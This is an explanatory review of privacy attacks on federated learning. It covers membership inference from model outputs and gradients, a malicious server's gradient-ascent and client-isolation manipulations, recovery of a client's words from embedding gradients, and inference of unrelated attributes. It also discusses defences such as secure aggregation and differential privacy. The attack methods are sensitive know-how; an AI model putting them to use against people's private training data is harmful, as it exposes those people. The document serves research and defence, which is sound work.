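# Early Membership Inference and Reconstruction Attacks on Gradients in Federated Learning, from Shallow to Deep Networks

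## What clients share in federated learning and who can see it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions who hold it. Each participant, or client, is typically a phone or an organisation such as a hospital. It trains on its own records and sends a central server only an update, a long list of numbers that the server uses to adjust the shared model. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google for data such as photos and typed messages, which are useful for training but private. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described a production system that served about 10 million phones a day. Hospitals and banks also train this way in much smaller groups, usually of five to ten clients according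 to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025).

A client computes its update from its records, but whether someone who reads the update can recover those records depends on exactly what the client sends and who can read it.

### A small network and its gradient

Take a network that Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images. An image of 32 × 32 pixels enters as 1,024 numbers. One layer turns these into 128 numbers, the next turns those into 64, and the last produces 10 scores, one per digit. All three layers are fully connected, which means that every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant called the bias:

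$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

Between layers, the network applies a non-linear activation function to each output separately. Without it, the three layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Shokri and Shmatikov used the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid is a smooth alternative that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

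The network has 140,106 parameters, which are its weights and biases. The first layer has 131,200 of them because each of its 128 outputs has a separate weight for every pixel.

The loss measures the network's error as a single number, which is small when the network gives the correct digit a high probability. The gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 140,106 parameters, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate η, from the parameters. Each step usually averages the gradients of several records, called a batch, and the average of 32 gradients still has 140,106 entries.

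Most image networks instead begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and apply the same few weights at every position. The first layer of a digit-reading network that McMahan and colleagues used has 32 filters of 5 × 5 weights, each with a bias, so it has only 832 of the network's 1,663,370 parameters. Nearly all the others are in a fully connected layer further back. Each entry of the first layer's gradient adds up contributions from all over the image, whereas a weight in a fully connected first layer applies to only one pixel.

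### From selected gradients to federated averaging

Shokri and Shmatikov's system came a year before the term "federated learning". They designed it for institutions, such as hospitals, that may not pool their records. In each cycle, a client downloads the latest parameters from a server, trains for one epoch (one pass through its own records), and calculates the change in each parameter. It then uploads only a fraction of those changes, normally the largest, and the server adds them to the joint model.

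In their experiments, clients came close to the accuracy of pooled data by sharing a small fraction of their parameters. Each client held 1 per cent of the data, which for MNIST is 600 images. On MNIST, a convolutional network reached 99.14 per cent accuracy when clients shared 10 per cent of the parameters and 98.71 per cent when they shared 1 per cent. Pooling all the data gave 99.17 per cent, and a client training alone got 93.16 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, a harder task, sharing 1 per cent reduced accuracy more. It gave 89.86 per cent, against 92.99 per cent with pooled data and 81.82 per cent for a client training alone. Sharing so little was also supposed to protect privacy, since most of the gradient never left the client. That argument was weak, because the server could still learn something about the local data, as Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving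 Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*.

McMahan and colleagues defined two protocols that nearly all the later attacks assume. In both, the server picks a random fraction of the clients for each round and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Under FedSGD, client $k$, which holds $n_k$ records, computes the average gradient $g_k$ over all of them and returns it. The server then takes one step for everyone:

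$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of records that the participating clients hold between them. Under FedAvg the client takes many steps itself before it sends anything. It cuts its records into batches of size $B$, applies $w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla \ell(w^k; b)$ for each batch $b$, and goes through all its records $E$ times. The server averages the resulting weights:

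$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

FedAvg is the same as FedSGD when each client makes one pass over its data in a single batch. With 600 images, five passes and batches of 10, a client takes 300 local steps per round. The extra steps were meant to reduce communication. With MNIST images distributed at random, FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while FedAvg with those settings needed 20. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, FedAvg cut the number of rounds by only about half, from 483 to 229.

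For privacy, it hardly matters whether a FedSGD client sends its gradient or its new weights, because the server knows $w_t$ and η and can compute $g_k = (w_t - w^k_{t+1})/\eta$. If a FedAvg client takes 300 local steps, the same calculation gives the sum of 300 gradients, and the client computed all but the first at weights the server has never seen. Zhao and colleagues consider hiding these intermediate states a real, if incidental, benefit of FedAvg.

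### Who sees what

A fellow client sees the least. It receives the joint model at the start of each round it takes part in and can subtract one version from the next. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that the difference is the sum of all clients' updates, so a client can subtract its own to get the combined update of the others. With only two clients, the result is exactly the other client's update, but with more it is a mixture that doesn't show which client contributed what. A phone that joins one round in hundreds doesn't receive consecutive versions to compare.

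The server is in a far better position because, in plain federated learning, it receives a separate update from every client in every round. It also knows the model architecture and the weights from which each client started. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses whatever it receives. Encryption in transit does not prevent this. Bonawitz and colleagues encrypted all traffic between phones and server, which stops a network eavesdropper, but the server must decrypt the updates before averaging them. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) allow such a server to store and process each client's updates separately, but not to redesign the model to suit an attack or send out weights other than those of the real joint model.

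A malicious server can choose weights or add layers solely to make clients' updates more revealing, because clients train whatever model they download. Clients have had little way to notice this. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), which redefined the field around privacy principles, acknowledged that current systems offer little verification of what the server computes. Google's newer design, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove to a remote party which code is running inside them.

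Members of the public who can query the finished model, or who extract its parameters from a phone, also have information they could use in an attack, but they do not see individual updates.

### What the attacker wants, and how to score it

Membership inference has the narrowest aim, to determine whether an exact record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was used can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

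In property inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a client's records share some attribute. Melis and colleagues argued that the interesting attributes are those the model does not need for its task. For example, a model trained to tell men from women in photographs does not need to capture whether the people in one client's pictures wear glasses. An attacker who finds this out has learned something about that client rather than about the task.

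Reconstruction, also called gradient inversion, goes furthest because it aims to produce the record itself. A reconstruction is easy to confuse with a class representative, a synthetic example typical of a class. The two can look alike when a class is one person's face, because a typical example then resembles every photo of that person, including the private ones. If the class is "female", however, a typical example is a generic face that identifies nobody.

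Each aim has its own metrics. Suppose an attacker examines 200 records, 100 of which were in the training data, and names 80 as members, 72 of them correctly. Precision, the share of named records that are members, is 0.90. Recall, the share of members found, is 0.72. Many attacks output a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers evaluate these with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

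An AUC averages over everyone, so it is a poor measure when the concern is the most exposed individual. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. An attack that correctly flags one member in 100 and wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000 looks useless on average. Yet with equal numbers of members and non-members, it correctly flags ten members for every non-member it wrongly flags.

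For reconstructed images the usual measure is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

$M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. With pixels from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30. Under one threshold in use, an image counts as leaked above 16 decibels. At 16 decibels, the typical pixel is off by about 16 per cent of the full brightness range. PSNR is only a rough guide to what a person would recognise, and Geiping and colleagues found cases where the set of reconstructions with the lower PSNR looked better.

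### Two protections

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, had each pair of clients agree on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9 and work modulo 100. The first and second share the mask 20, the first and third 50, and the second and third 30. The server receives 75, 17 and 29, which look random, but their sum modulo 100 is 21, the true total. Because phones can drop out, the full protocol splits the secrets behind the masks among the clients, so that if enough of them remain, they can cancel the masks of those that dropped out. Each client also adds a second, private mask, which stops the server from using this recovery step to expose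 the update of a client that is merely late.

Secure aggregation hides everything except the sum, so how well it protects a client depends on how many clients are in the sum. In Google's production system, the server's computation grew with the square of the number of clients, which limited each secure sum to hundreds of clients. The 2016 analysis allowed for a server that lies about which clients have dropped out, but it left arbitrarily malicious servers for later work.

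Differential privacy works on the content of the output. It limits how much any one record, or any one client, can change what comes out. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, gives the standard definition. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one unit and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

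$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

A small ε means that an observer of the output can hardly tell the two datasets apart. In practice, the algorithm clips each contribution to a fixed maximum size and then adds random noise in proportion to that size. If the datasets differ by one record, the guarantee limits membership inference but not property inference, because hundreds of a client's records can share a property. If they differ by one client with all its records, the guarantee limits both. If the server adds the noise after averaging, it protects clients from users of the model but not from the server itself.

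Shokri and Shmatikov offered differential privacy as an option but reported the budget ε per uploaded parameter, so a client's total is much larger. Their convolutional network for MNIST has 105,506 parameters. If a client uploads a tenth of them with an ε of 0.001 each, the low end of the range they plotted, it uses a total ε of about 10.5 in one epoch, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

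### Why updates looked safe

Basic federated learning included neither protection, but its designers thought it offered some privacy without them. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update is the minimum needed to improve one particular model, that the server can discard it immediately after use, and that it can never contain more information than the records it was computed from and will generally contain much less. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the "ephemeral and focused nature" of the updates enhanced privacy, and they kept updates only in memory, so there was no log to steal. Averaging over many records, and then over many clients, seemed to remove the remaining risk. Geiping and colleagues later wrote that the prevailing view was that aggregation makes the original data impossible to recover.

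Each point is true but limited. Deleting updates protects against an attacker who gains access later, but not against a server that reads them on arrival. The proven bound on information still allows an update to contain the whole record. For a single MNIST image, the small network above produces an update of 140,106 numbers from only 1,024 pixels. Averaging doesn't protect a client with one new photo, because there is nothing to average it with.

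The designers of federated learning recognized some of the privacy risk in sharing updates. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that for some simple text models the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words a user has typed, but they expected the summed gradients of a convolutional network to be a harder target. In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that the server had to be trustworthy enough to handle each client's update, and added that one client's effect on the final model is typically negligible. They trained a model that decides when Google's keyboard should suggest a search, using about 100 phones per round. They did so without secure aggregation or differential privacy, so the server could read every phone's update.

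## Membership inference from a model's outputs and gradients

An attacker may not need the updates. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider can often tell from a model's outputs alone whether a particular record was among the thousands used to train it. Shokri and his coauthor Shmatikov had designed the selective gradient-sharing system of 2015. The new attack targeted ordinary, non-federated classifiers, some of them built by Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, and the attacker saw no weights, gradients or updates.

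### Shadow models

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and it is usually more confident about records from its training set than about new ones. An attacker who holds a record and knows its correct class could therefore guess "member" whenever the confidence is high. But the right threshold is hard to choose, because some classes are easy and a good model is also confident about new examples of them. Labelled examples of members and non-members would let the attacker choose it, but the training set is secret. Shokri and colleagues avoided this problem by using shadow models, which imitate the target model but have training sets chosen by the attacker.

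The attacker collects data that resembles the target's training data and trains each shadow model on a different sample of it, using the target's learning algorithm or, if the algorithm is secret, the same commercial service. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of records left out of its training, and labels the outputs "in" and "out" respectively. On these labelled outputs the attacker trains a classifier that takes a record's true class and the list of probabilities and predicts "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack classifier for each class, since a confidence that is suspicious for one class may be normal for another. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the candidate record and passes the output to the attack classifier for the record's class.

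The attack by Shokri and colleagues needs data similar to the target model's training data, which may be hard to find. An attacker who has none can generate it by querying the target model. The attacker starts from a random record, changes a few features at a time and keeps each change that raises the model's confidence in a chosen class. On shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features, one for each product, this took an average of 156 queries per synthetic record. Shokri and colleagues warned that the search may fail for high-resolution images, where the space of possible inputs is far larger.

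The shopping records gave the strongest results. The target model was trained on 10,000 customers' records to sort customers into 100 purchasing styles. With 20 shadow models, the median precision across classes was 94 per cent against Google's service and 74 per cent against Amazon's default settings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and recall was close to 100 per cent. With shadow models trained only on synthetic records from the search, precision against the Google model was still 90 per cent, but recall fell to 53 per cent. On hospital records from Texas, where the target predicted a patient's main procedure, precision exceeded 70 per cent for half of the 100 procedures.

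### The role of overfitting

A model overfits when it does much better on its training records than on new records from the same population. Shokri and colleagues compared this gap with the success of the attack on a series of Google-trained models:

| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
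| Shopping, 20 classes | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |

Where the gap between accuracy in training and on new records was small, the attacker did little better than guessing. The gap grows with the number of classes, but the number of classes also matters separately, because a model with 100 classes returns 100 numbers to analyse while a model with two returns effectively one. The type of model matters too. On the 100-class shopping task, one Amazon model had a wider gap than Google's, with 100 per cent accuracy in training and 50.4 per cent on new records, but the attack's median precision was lower against it than against Google's, at 84 per cent.

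Restricting the model's output gave limited protection. When a locally trained shopping model returned only the most likely class, without its probability, the attack's precision fell from 87 to 60 per cent, but its recall stayed at 99 per cent. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, helped more. A moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy from 92 to 77 per cent and raised the model's test accuracy from 66 to 72 per cent. These results suggested that good training practice also protected privacy, and that a model that generalises well would reveal little about its training data.

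### The gradient of a candidate record

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) tested that suggestion in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* for an attacker who has the model's weights as well as its outputs, as the server and every client do in federated learning.

They first applied the earlier attack to the outputs of the hidden layers too. They tested this on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. The attack was 74.6 per cent accurate with the final output alone, and adding the outputs of the two layers before it did not change this. Early layers extract simple features such as edges, which look much the same in members and non-members.

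The gradient of the candidate record was more useful. The attacker runs the record through the model, computes the loss for its correct label and differentiates that loss with respect to every weight. This requires only the weights and the record, and the attacker does not read the gradient from any client's update.

It differs between members and non-members because of what training does. The final layer of a classifier shows this most simply. If $h$ is the vector of numbers entering that layer, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, then for the usual loss the gradient of the layer's weights is

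$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - y)\,h^{\top}$$

Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for a member and 0.60 for a similar non-member. The correct-class entry of $p - y$ is then −0.01 for the member and −0.40 for the non-member, so that part of the gradient is about forty times as large for the non-member. Training only has to bring the members' average gradient to zero, so large individual gradients could in principle cancel out. But a network with millions of weights can fit most of its records individually, which makes their gradients shrink too. When Nasr and colleagues tracked the last-layer gradients of a model trained on shopping data, those of members shrank from epoch to epoch, while those of non-members did not.

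A raw gradient can have millions of entries, so the attack uses a second neural network to process it. This attack network has a separate component for each layer's gradient, and others for the layers' outputs, the loss and the true label. An encoder combines the results into an estimated probability that the record is a member. To train the attack network, the attacker needs some records known to be members and some known not to be.

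They tested the attacks on models that other people had trained and published. The best of these was a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network, with 82 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-100. The attack on its gradients was right 74.3 per cent of the time, so the model leaked membership information even though it generalised well. For the attack on its outputs alone, the paper gives 54.5 per cent in the introduction and 67.7 per cent in the detailed results. The second figure appears beside the other measurements for the same model, so the gain from gradients is probably nearer to seven points than to twenty.

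The comparison with ResNet, another deep convolutional network, suggests that overfitting alone does not predict how vulnerable a model is. The two models had similar gaps between training and test accuracy (89 against 73 per cent for ResNet, 100 against 82 per cent for DenseNet), but the gradient attack reached only 64.3 per cent accuracy on ResNet, ten points less than on DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues attributed the difference to capacity, since a larger network has more room to store details of individual images while it learns the general patterns. DenseNet had 25.6 million parameters and ResNet 1.7 million. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate capacity, because the networks also differ in design and only DenseNet had fitted every training image.

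### Attacks during federated training

In federated learning, the attacker sees the model many times. Nasr and colleagues simulated four clients that each trained for one epoch per round before the server averaged their weights. A server attacking a client uses the weights that client uploaded to compute the candidate's gradient, outputs and loss, and repeats this for several rounds. A client can do the same only with the averaged model. In both cases, the attack network receives the values from all observed rounds together, because how they change over time is also informative.

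Limited computing resources restricted the attack to five observed rounds, and its accuracy depended heavily on which rounds were chosen. Against AlexNet, a server reached 57.4 per cent accuracy when it observed rounds in the range 5 to 25, and 85.1 per cent in the range 100 to 300. A network learns features common to many images early in training and fits the unusual ones later.

An attacker can also interfere. Instead of lowering the loss on a candidate record $x$, the attacker raises it by adding the gradient to the weights, a step known as gradient ascent:

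$$W \leftarrow W + \gamma\,\frac{\partial L_x}{\partial W}$$

Here γ sets the strength of the push. The server then sends the altered weights to the clients. If one of them holds $x$, its local training soon lowers the loss on $x$ again, because $x$ is in its training data. If no client holds $x$, none trains on it to undo the change, and the loss stays high. Repeating the push in every round widens the difference between the two cases. A malicious client can do the same through its own upload, though the server's averaging dilutes the effect.

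The server has one more option, which is to isolate a client. It stops sending that client the average of everyone's weights and lets it continue alone, so the client's model adapts ever more closely to its own records. These are the accuracies on DenseNet and on a fully connected network for the Texas hospital records:

| Attacker | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Client, observing only | 72.2% | 62.4% |
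| Client, gradient ascent | 76.7% | 66.4% |
| Server, observing only | 79.2% | 66.4% |
| Server, gradient ascent | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Server, isolating the client | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| Server, isolation and gradient ascent | 87.3% | 71.7% |

The paper's 87.3 per cent for isolating a client thus reflects two manipulations combined. The team tested gradient ascent on only 100 members and 100 non-members, so a three-point gain on one model would not be convincing by itself. But the server gained about three points on each of the four models they tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

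Averaging gave clients some protection from one another. Against AlexNet, an attacking client's accuracy fell from 89.0 per cent with two participants to 67.2 per cent with five. Nasr and colleagues did not test the attack at the scale of a production system.

### How to read an accuracy of 79 per cent

All these accuracies come from test sets with equal numbers of members and non-members, but the proportions may be very different in practice. Suppose the passive server's error rate on DenseNet is the same for both groups, so that it correctly flags 79.2 per cent of members and wrongly flags 20.8 per cent of non-members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, then among 10,000 candidates it flags 79 members and 2,059 non-members, so fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged candidates are members.

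The attacker in these experiments also had a lot of prior knowledge. For the federated CIFAR-100 tests, each client held 30,000 images, and the attack network trained on 15,000 known members and 5,000 known non-members. A server that already knew half of a client's records would gain little from the attack. Nasr and colleagues also built a version that needs no membership labels. It compresses the same inputs into one score, splits the candidates into two clusters and labels the cluster with the smaller gradients as members. On the published DenseNet it was right 71.2 per cent of the time, three points below the supervised attack and seven above one trained on a shadow model, so known members improved the result but were not essential. The attack by a client is also affected by overlap between the clients' datasets, because CIFAR-100 is too small to give four clients 30,000 separate images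 each.

More seriously, average accuracy can hide an attack's failure to identify members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with a simple attack that calls a record a member if its loss is low. On a well-trained image classifier, the attack was right 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one non-member in 1,000, it found no members. Low loss is poor evidence of membership because easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Nearly all of the attack's success came from correctly classifying high-loss images as non-members.

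Their remedy was to judge each record against itself. The attacker trains some shadow models with the candidate record and others without it, and notes the loss on that record each time. This gives two distributions of losses, which the attacker approximates by normal curves. If $\ell$ is the loss of the candidate on the real target, the attack computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with the record})}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

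and calls the record a member when the ratio is large. An easy image has a low loss under both curves, so it no longer counts as a member by default. At low false-positive rates this likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, found about ten times as many members as earlier methods. Carlini and colleagues urged researchers to report results at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent or less, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats a low rate as the convention.

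By this measure, attacks on gradients still outperform attacks on the loss. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) found likelihood-ratio attacks on gradients up to ten times more reliable than loss-based attacks, which did not work after only five training steps. The accuracies that Nasr and colleagues reported for federated training, however, do not show how many records an attacker could have confidently identified as members.

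### Federated membership inference in 2025 and 2026

For an honest-but-curious server the number can be large. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, designed an attack that needs neither known members nor shadow models. The server computes the candidate's gradient $g_x$ on the joint model, as Nasr's attacker does, and then compares it with the update $I_k$ that each client $k$ actually sent:

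$$M_k = \frac{\langle I_k,\, g_x\rangle}{\lVert I_k\rVert\,\lVert g_x\rVert}$$

This is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If a client's update is the average gradient of $n$ records and $x$ is one of them, the numerator contains the term $\lVert g_x\rVert^2/n$. The gradients of unrelated records tend to be nearly perpendicular in a space of millions of dimensions, so the other records add little to the numerator, and the term from $x$ can be large enough to detect.

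Zhu and colleagues assume that no two clients hold the same record, so at most one client can have trained on it. The server fits a normal curve to the other clients' similarities, after removing any that are suspiciously high, and calculates how unusual the target client's similarity is by comparison. It then averages the result over all rounds. With ten clients and 300 rounds on CIFAR-100, the attack found 68.7 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent against an 18-layer ResNet, and 67.0 per cent against AlexNet. An attack that used only the size of the candidate's gradient found 0.26 and 0.14 per cent. A small gradient, like a low loss, may mean only that the image is easy to classify. The gradient-size attack is much cruder than Nasr's attack network, which used whole gradients and was trained on labelled examples.

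The results varied with the data and the model. On photographs of skin conditions, the attack on the same ResNet found 31.8 per cent of members, although its AUC was only 0.62, which would have made the attack look weak. Against an image generator, it found 4.5 per cent.

In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the server needs each client's separate update for its comparison, so secure aggregation would prevent the attack. Some other attacks track the joint model's loss or confidence on a record from round to round. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) calls these trend-based attacks, as opposed to those based on updates.

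In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks that use such histories, some from the server's position and some from a client's, on a ResNet that ten clients had trained on CIFAR-100. Without any defence, the average AUC was 0.77 and the best attack reached 0.89. They also tested whether sharing fewer gradients protects privacy, an idea Shokri and Shmatikov had built into their system. When two of the ten clients sent only part of their gradients, all seven attacks scored slightly higher.

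Later attacks also built on gradient ascent. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes a dishonest server that plants specially constructed weights in the joint model to test for one target record. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), malicious clients craft poisoned updates for the same purpose. The paper reports accuracy from the most successful round, which a real attacker could not easily identify.

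Some attacks that only query a model also no longer need the shadow models and trained attack classifier used in 2016. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes one such attack on a federated image classifier. Unlike reconstruction, all of these methods still need a candidate record.

Researchers' views on defences depend on which attacks they tested. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, reports that knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions, typically cuts attack accuracy to between 50 and 55 per cent while changing the model's own accuracy only slightly. Bai and colleagues, however, argue that defences which reduce overfitting in the final model do little against an attacker who has seen every earlier version.

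In Bai and colleagues' experiments, when two clients used differentially private training, the average AUC fell to 0.57, but one attack still scored 0.81. When only some clients use a defense, their records also behave differently from those of clients that trained normally, which makes it easier to tell whose records are whose. Bai and colleagues therefore had the defending clients cooperate. In each round, these clients train on different classes, so that each record is used less, and they add noise that cancels out when the server averages their updates. With two cooperating clients, the AUCs of the seven attacks fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. The scheme requires clients that trust one another, such as several devices with one owner.

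In 2025 the US standards agency NIST ran a public contest to test membership inference on models trained on soybean genetic data. There were four clients, one of which cooperated with the server. Entrants could only query the clients' models, and had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that scored best on the unprotected models. It combines seven attack classifiers with the loss on each record. Its accuracy was 53 per cent without differential privacy, 38 per cent at ε = 200 and 25 per cent at ε = 10. Random answers would give about 26 per cent.

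The middle figure is surprising because an ε of 200 gives practically no formal guarantee, yet the noise still disrupted the attack without stopping it. On the cooperating client's data, where the true answers were known, the attack found 4 of 13 members (31 per cent) at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With so few members, the percentage is only a rough indication. The contest conditions also favoured attackers, since the models had trained for 100 epochs on few plants with 125,767 genetic features each.

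Stronger noise removed the signal, but also most of the model's usefulness. Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of federated training with the same data, on a task with four possible answers. The unprotected model classified about 93 per cent of new plants correctly. Accuracy fell to between 80 and 85 per cent at ε = 200, and to between 16 and 47 per cent at ε = 10.

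## Words and attributes revealed by a shared update

In Nasr and colleagues' attacks, the attacker starts with a candidate record and computes its gradient with the model. An attacker can also extract information directly from clients' updates. If the model processes text, an update can reveal which words were in the client's batch. Melis and colleagues showed this and also inferred attributes of the data unrelated to the model's task. In their experiments, the attacker is an ordinary client that analyses the combined update of the other clients, but a server could apply the same methods to each client's update.

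### The words in a batch

A text model begins with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The model looks up the row for each word in the input. Models that process lists of places or other discrete items work the same way. The rows are parameters, so training adjusts them along with the other weights.

Let $W_v$ be the row for word $v$, and let the batch contain the words $s_1, \dots, s_n$. At position $i$ the model receives $e_i = W_{s_i}$. The loss depends on row $v$ only through the positions where $v$ occurs, so the chain rule gives

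$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_v} = \sum_{i:\; s_i = v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

If $v$ does not occur in the batch, the sum has no terms and the gradient of its row is exactly zero. If $v$ does occur, the gradient is almost always non-zero. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, lists exceptions such as masked words, rounding and contributions that cancel out. Apart from these cases, the attacker can tell which words occur in the batch by noting which rows have a non-zero gradient. McMahan and colleagues anticipated this in their footnote about simple text models.

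The non-zero rows reveal which words are present but not their order or frequency. Some models also have a table with one row per position in the sentence, and its non-zero rows reveal the length of the longest sentence in the batch (*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, 2022).

To test whether a text was in the training data, the attacker records the set of words $V_t$ revealed in each round $t$. The attacker calls the text a member if its set of words $V_r$ is a subset of $V_t$ for at least one round.

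Suppose the vocabulary has five words, each with a row of two numbers, and a client trains on a batch of two very short reviews, "doctor late" and "nurse kind". The gradient might look like this:

| Word | Gradient of its row |
|---|---|
| doctor | (0.3, −0.1) |
| nurse | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| kind | (0.1, 0.2) |
| late | (−0.4, 0.1) |
| rude | (0, 0) |

The review "doctor late" correctly passes the test, and "doctor rude" fails because the row for "rude" is zero. But "nurse late" also passes, although nobody wrote it, because it combines a word from each review. Every text in the batch passes, so recall is perfect, and false positives like this one lower only the precision.

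Melis and colleagues measured the precision with two clients over 3,000 training steps. One model predicted the scores of Yelp health-care reviews, using a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The other predicted the gender of FourSquare users from the places they had visited in New York, using a vocabulary of 30,000 locations.

| Yelp: reviews per batch | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
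| Yelp: precision | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| FourSquare: users per batch | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| FourSquare: precision | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Precision falls as batches grow because a larger batch contains more of the vocabulary, so it is more likely to contain every word of a text that was not in it. The attacker also compares each candidate with thousands of batches, and one accidental match is enough for a false positive. The attack tolerated larger batches on FourSquare, probably because its vocabulary is six times as large and two people's lists of places overlap less than the words of two reviews.

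Shrinking the vocabulary hides rare words by keeping them out of the model, but it also makes the model worse. When Melis and colleagues cut the FourSquare vocabulary from 30,000 locations to 3,000, the attack's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and the gender classifier's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. On a collection of student essays and reviews, cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the attack's precision from 0.94 to 0.82 and the sentiment classifier's AUC from 0.91 to 0.84.

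In many current language models the leak is harder to read because they use a single table both to look up words and to score every possible next word. The scoring gives nearly every row a non-zero gradient, even for words that did not occur. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, tested both designs on the combined update of four clients with 32 sentences each. For Pythia-160M, which has separate tables, they identified 866 of the 921 distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) from the non-zero rows, with no false positives. The last token of a sentence is only predicted and never looked up, which may explain some of the 55 they missed. For GPT-2, which has one shared table, they shortlisted the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients. The list included 875 of the 906 tokens, but nearly four in five of its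 entries were wrong. Attacks that recover whole sentences start from such a list.

*AEGIS* hides the pattern by adding noise to every row of the embedding gradient. The gradients of later layers also reveal which words the client used, so the defence also freezes the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, and adds noise to the gradients of certain fully connected layers. Across 11 language models, it reduced the share of words that attacks recovered, measured by an overlap score called ROUGE-1, from at least 87 per cent to 0.5 per cent or less.

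### Attributes unrelated to the task

A list of words is often enough to infer something more sensitive. Melis and colleagues studied a shared model that only predicted the scores of Yelp reviews. They trained a simple classifier on the words revealed by the model's updates, and it identified the reviewed doctor's specialty almost perfectly. "Heart" and "monitor" indicated cardiologists, and "depression" and "sessions" indicated psychiatrists.

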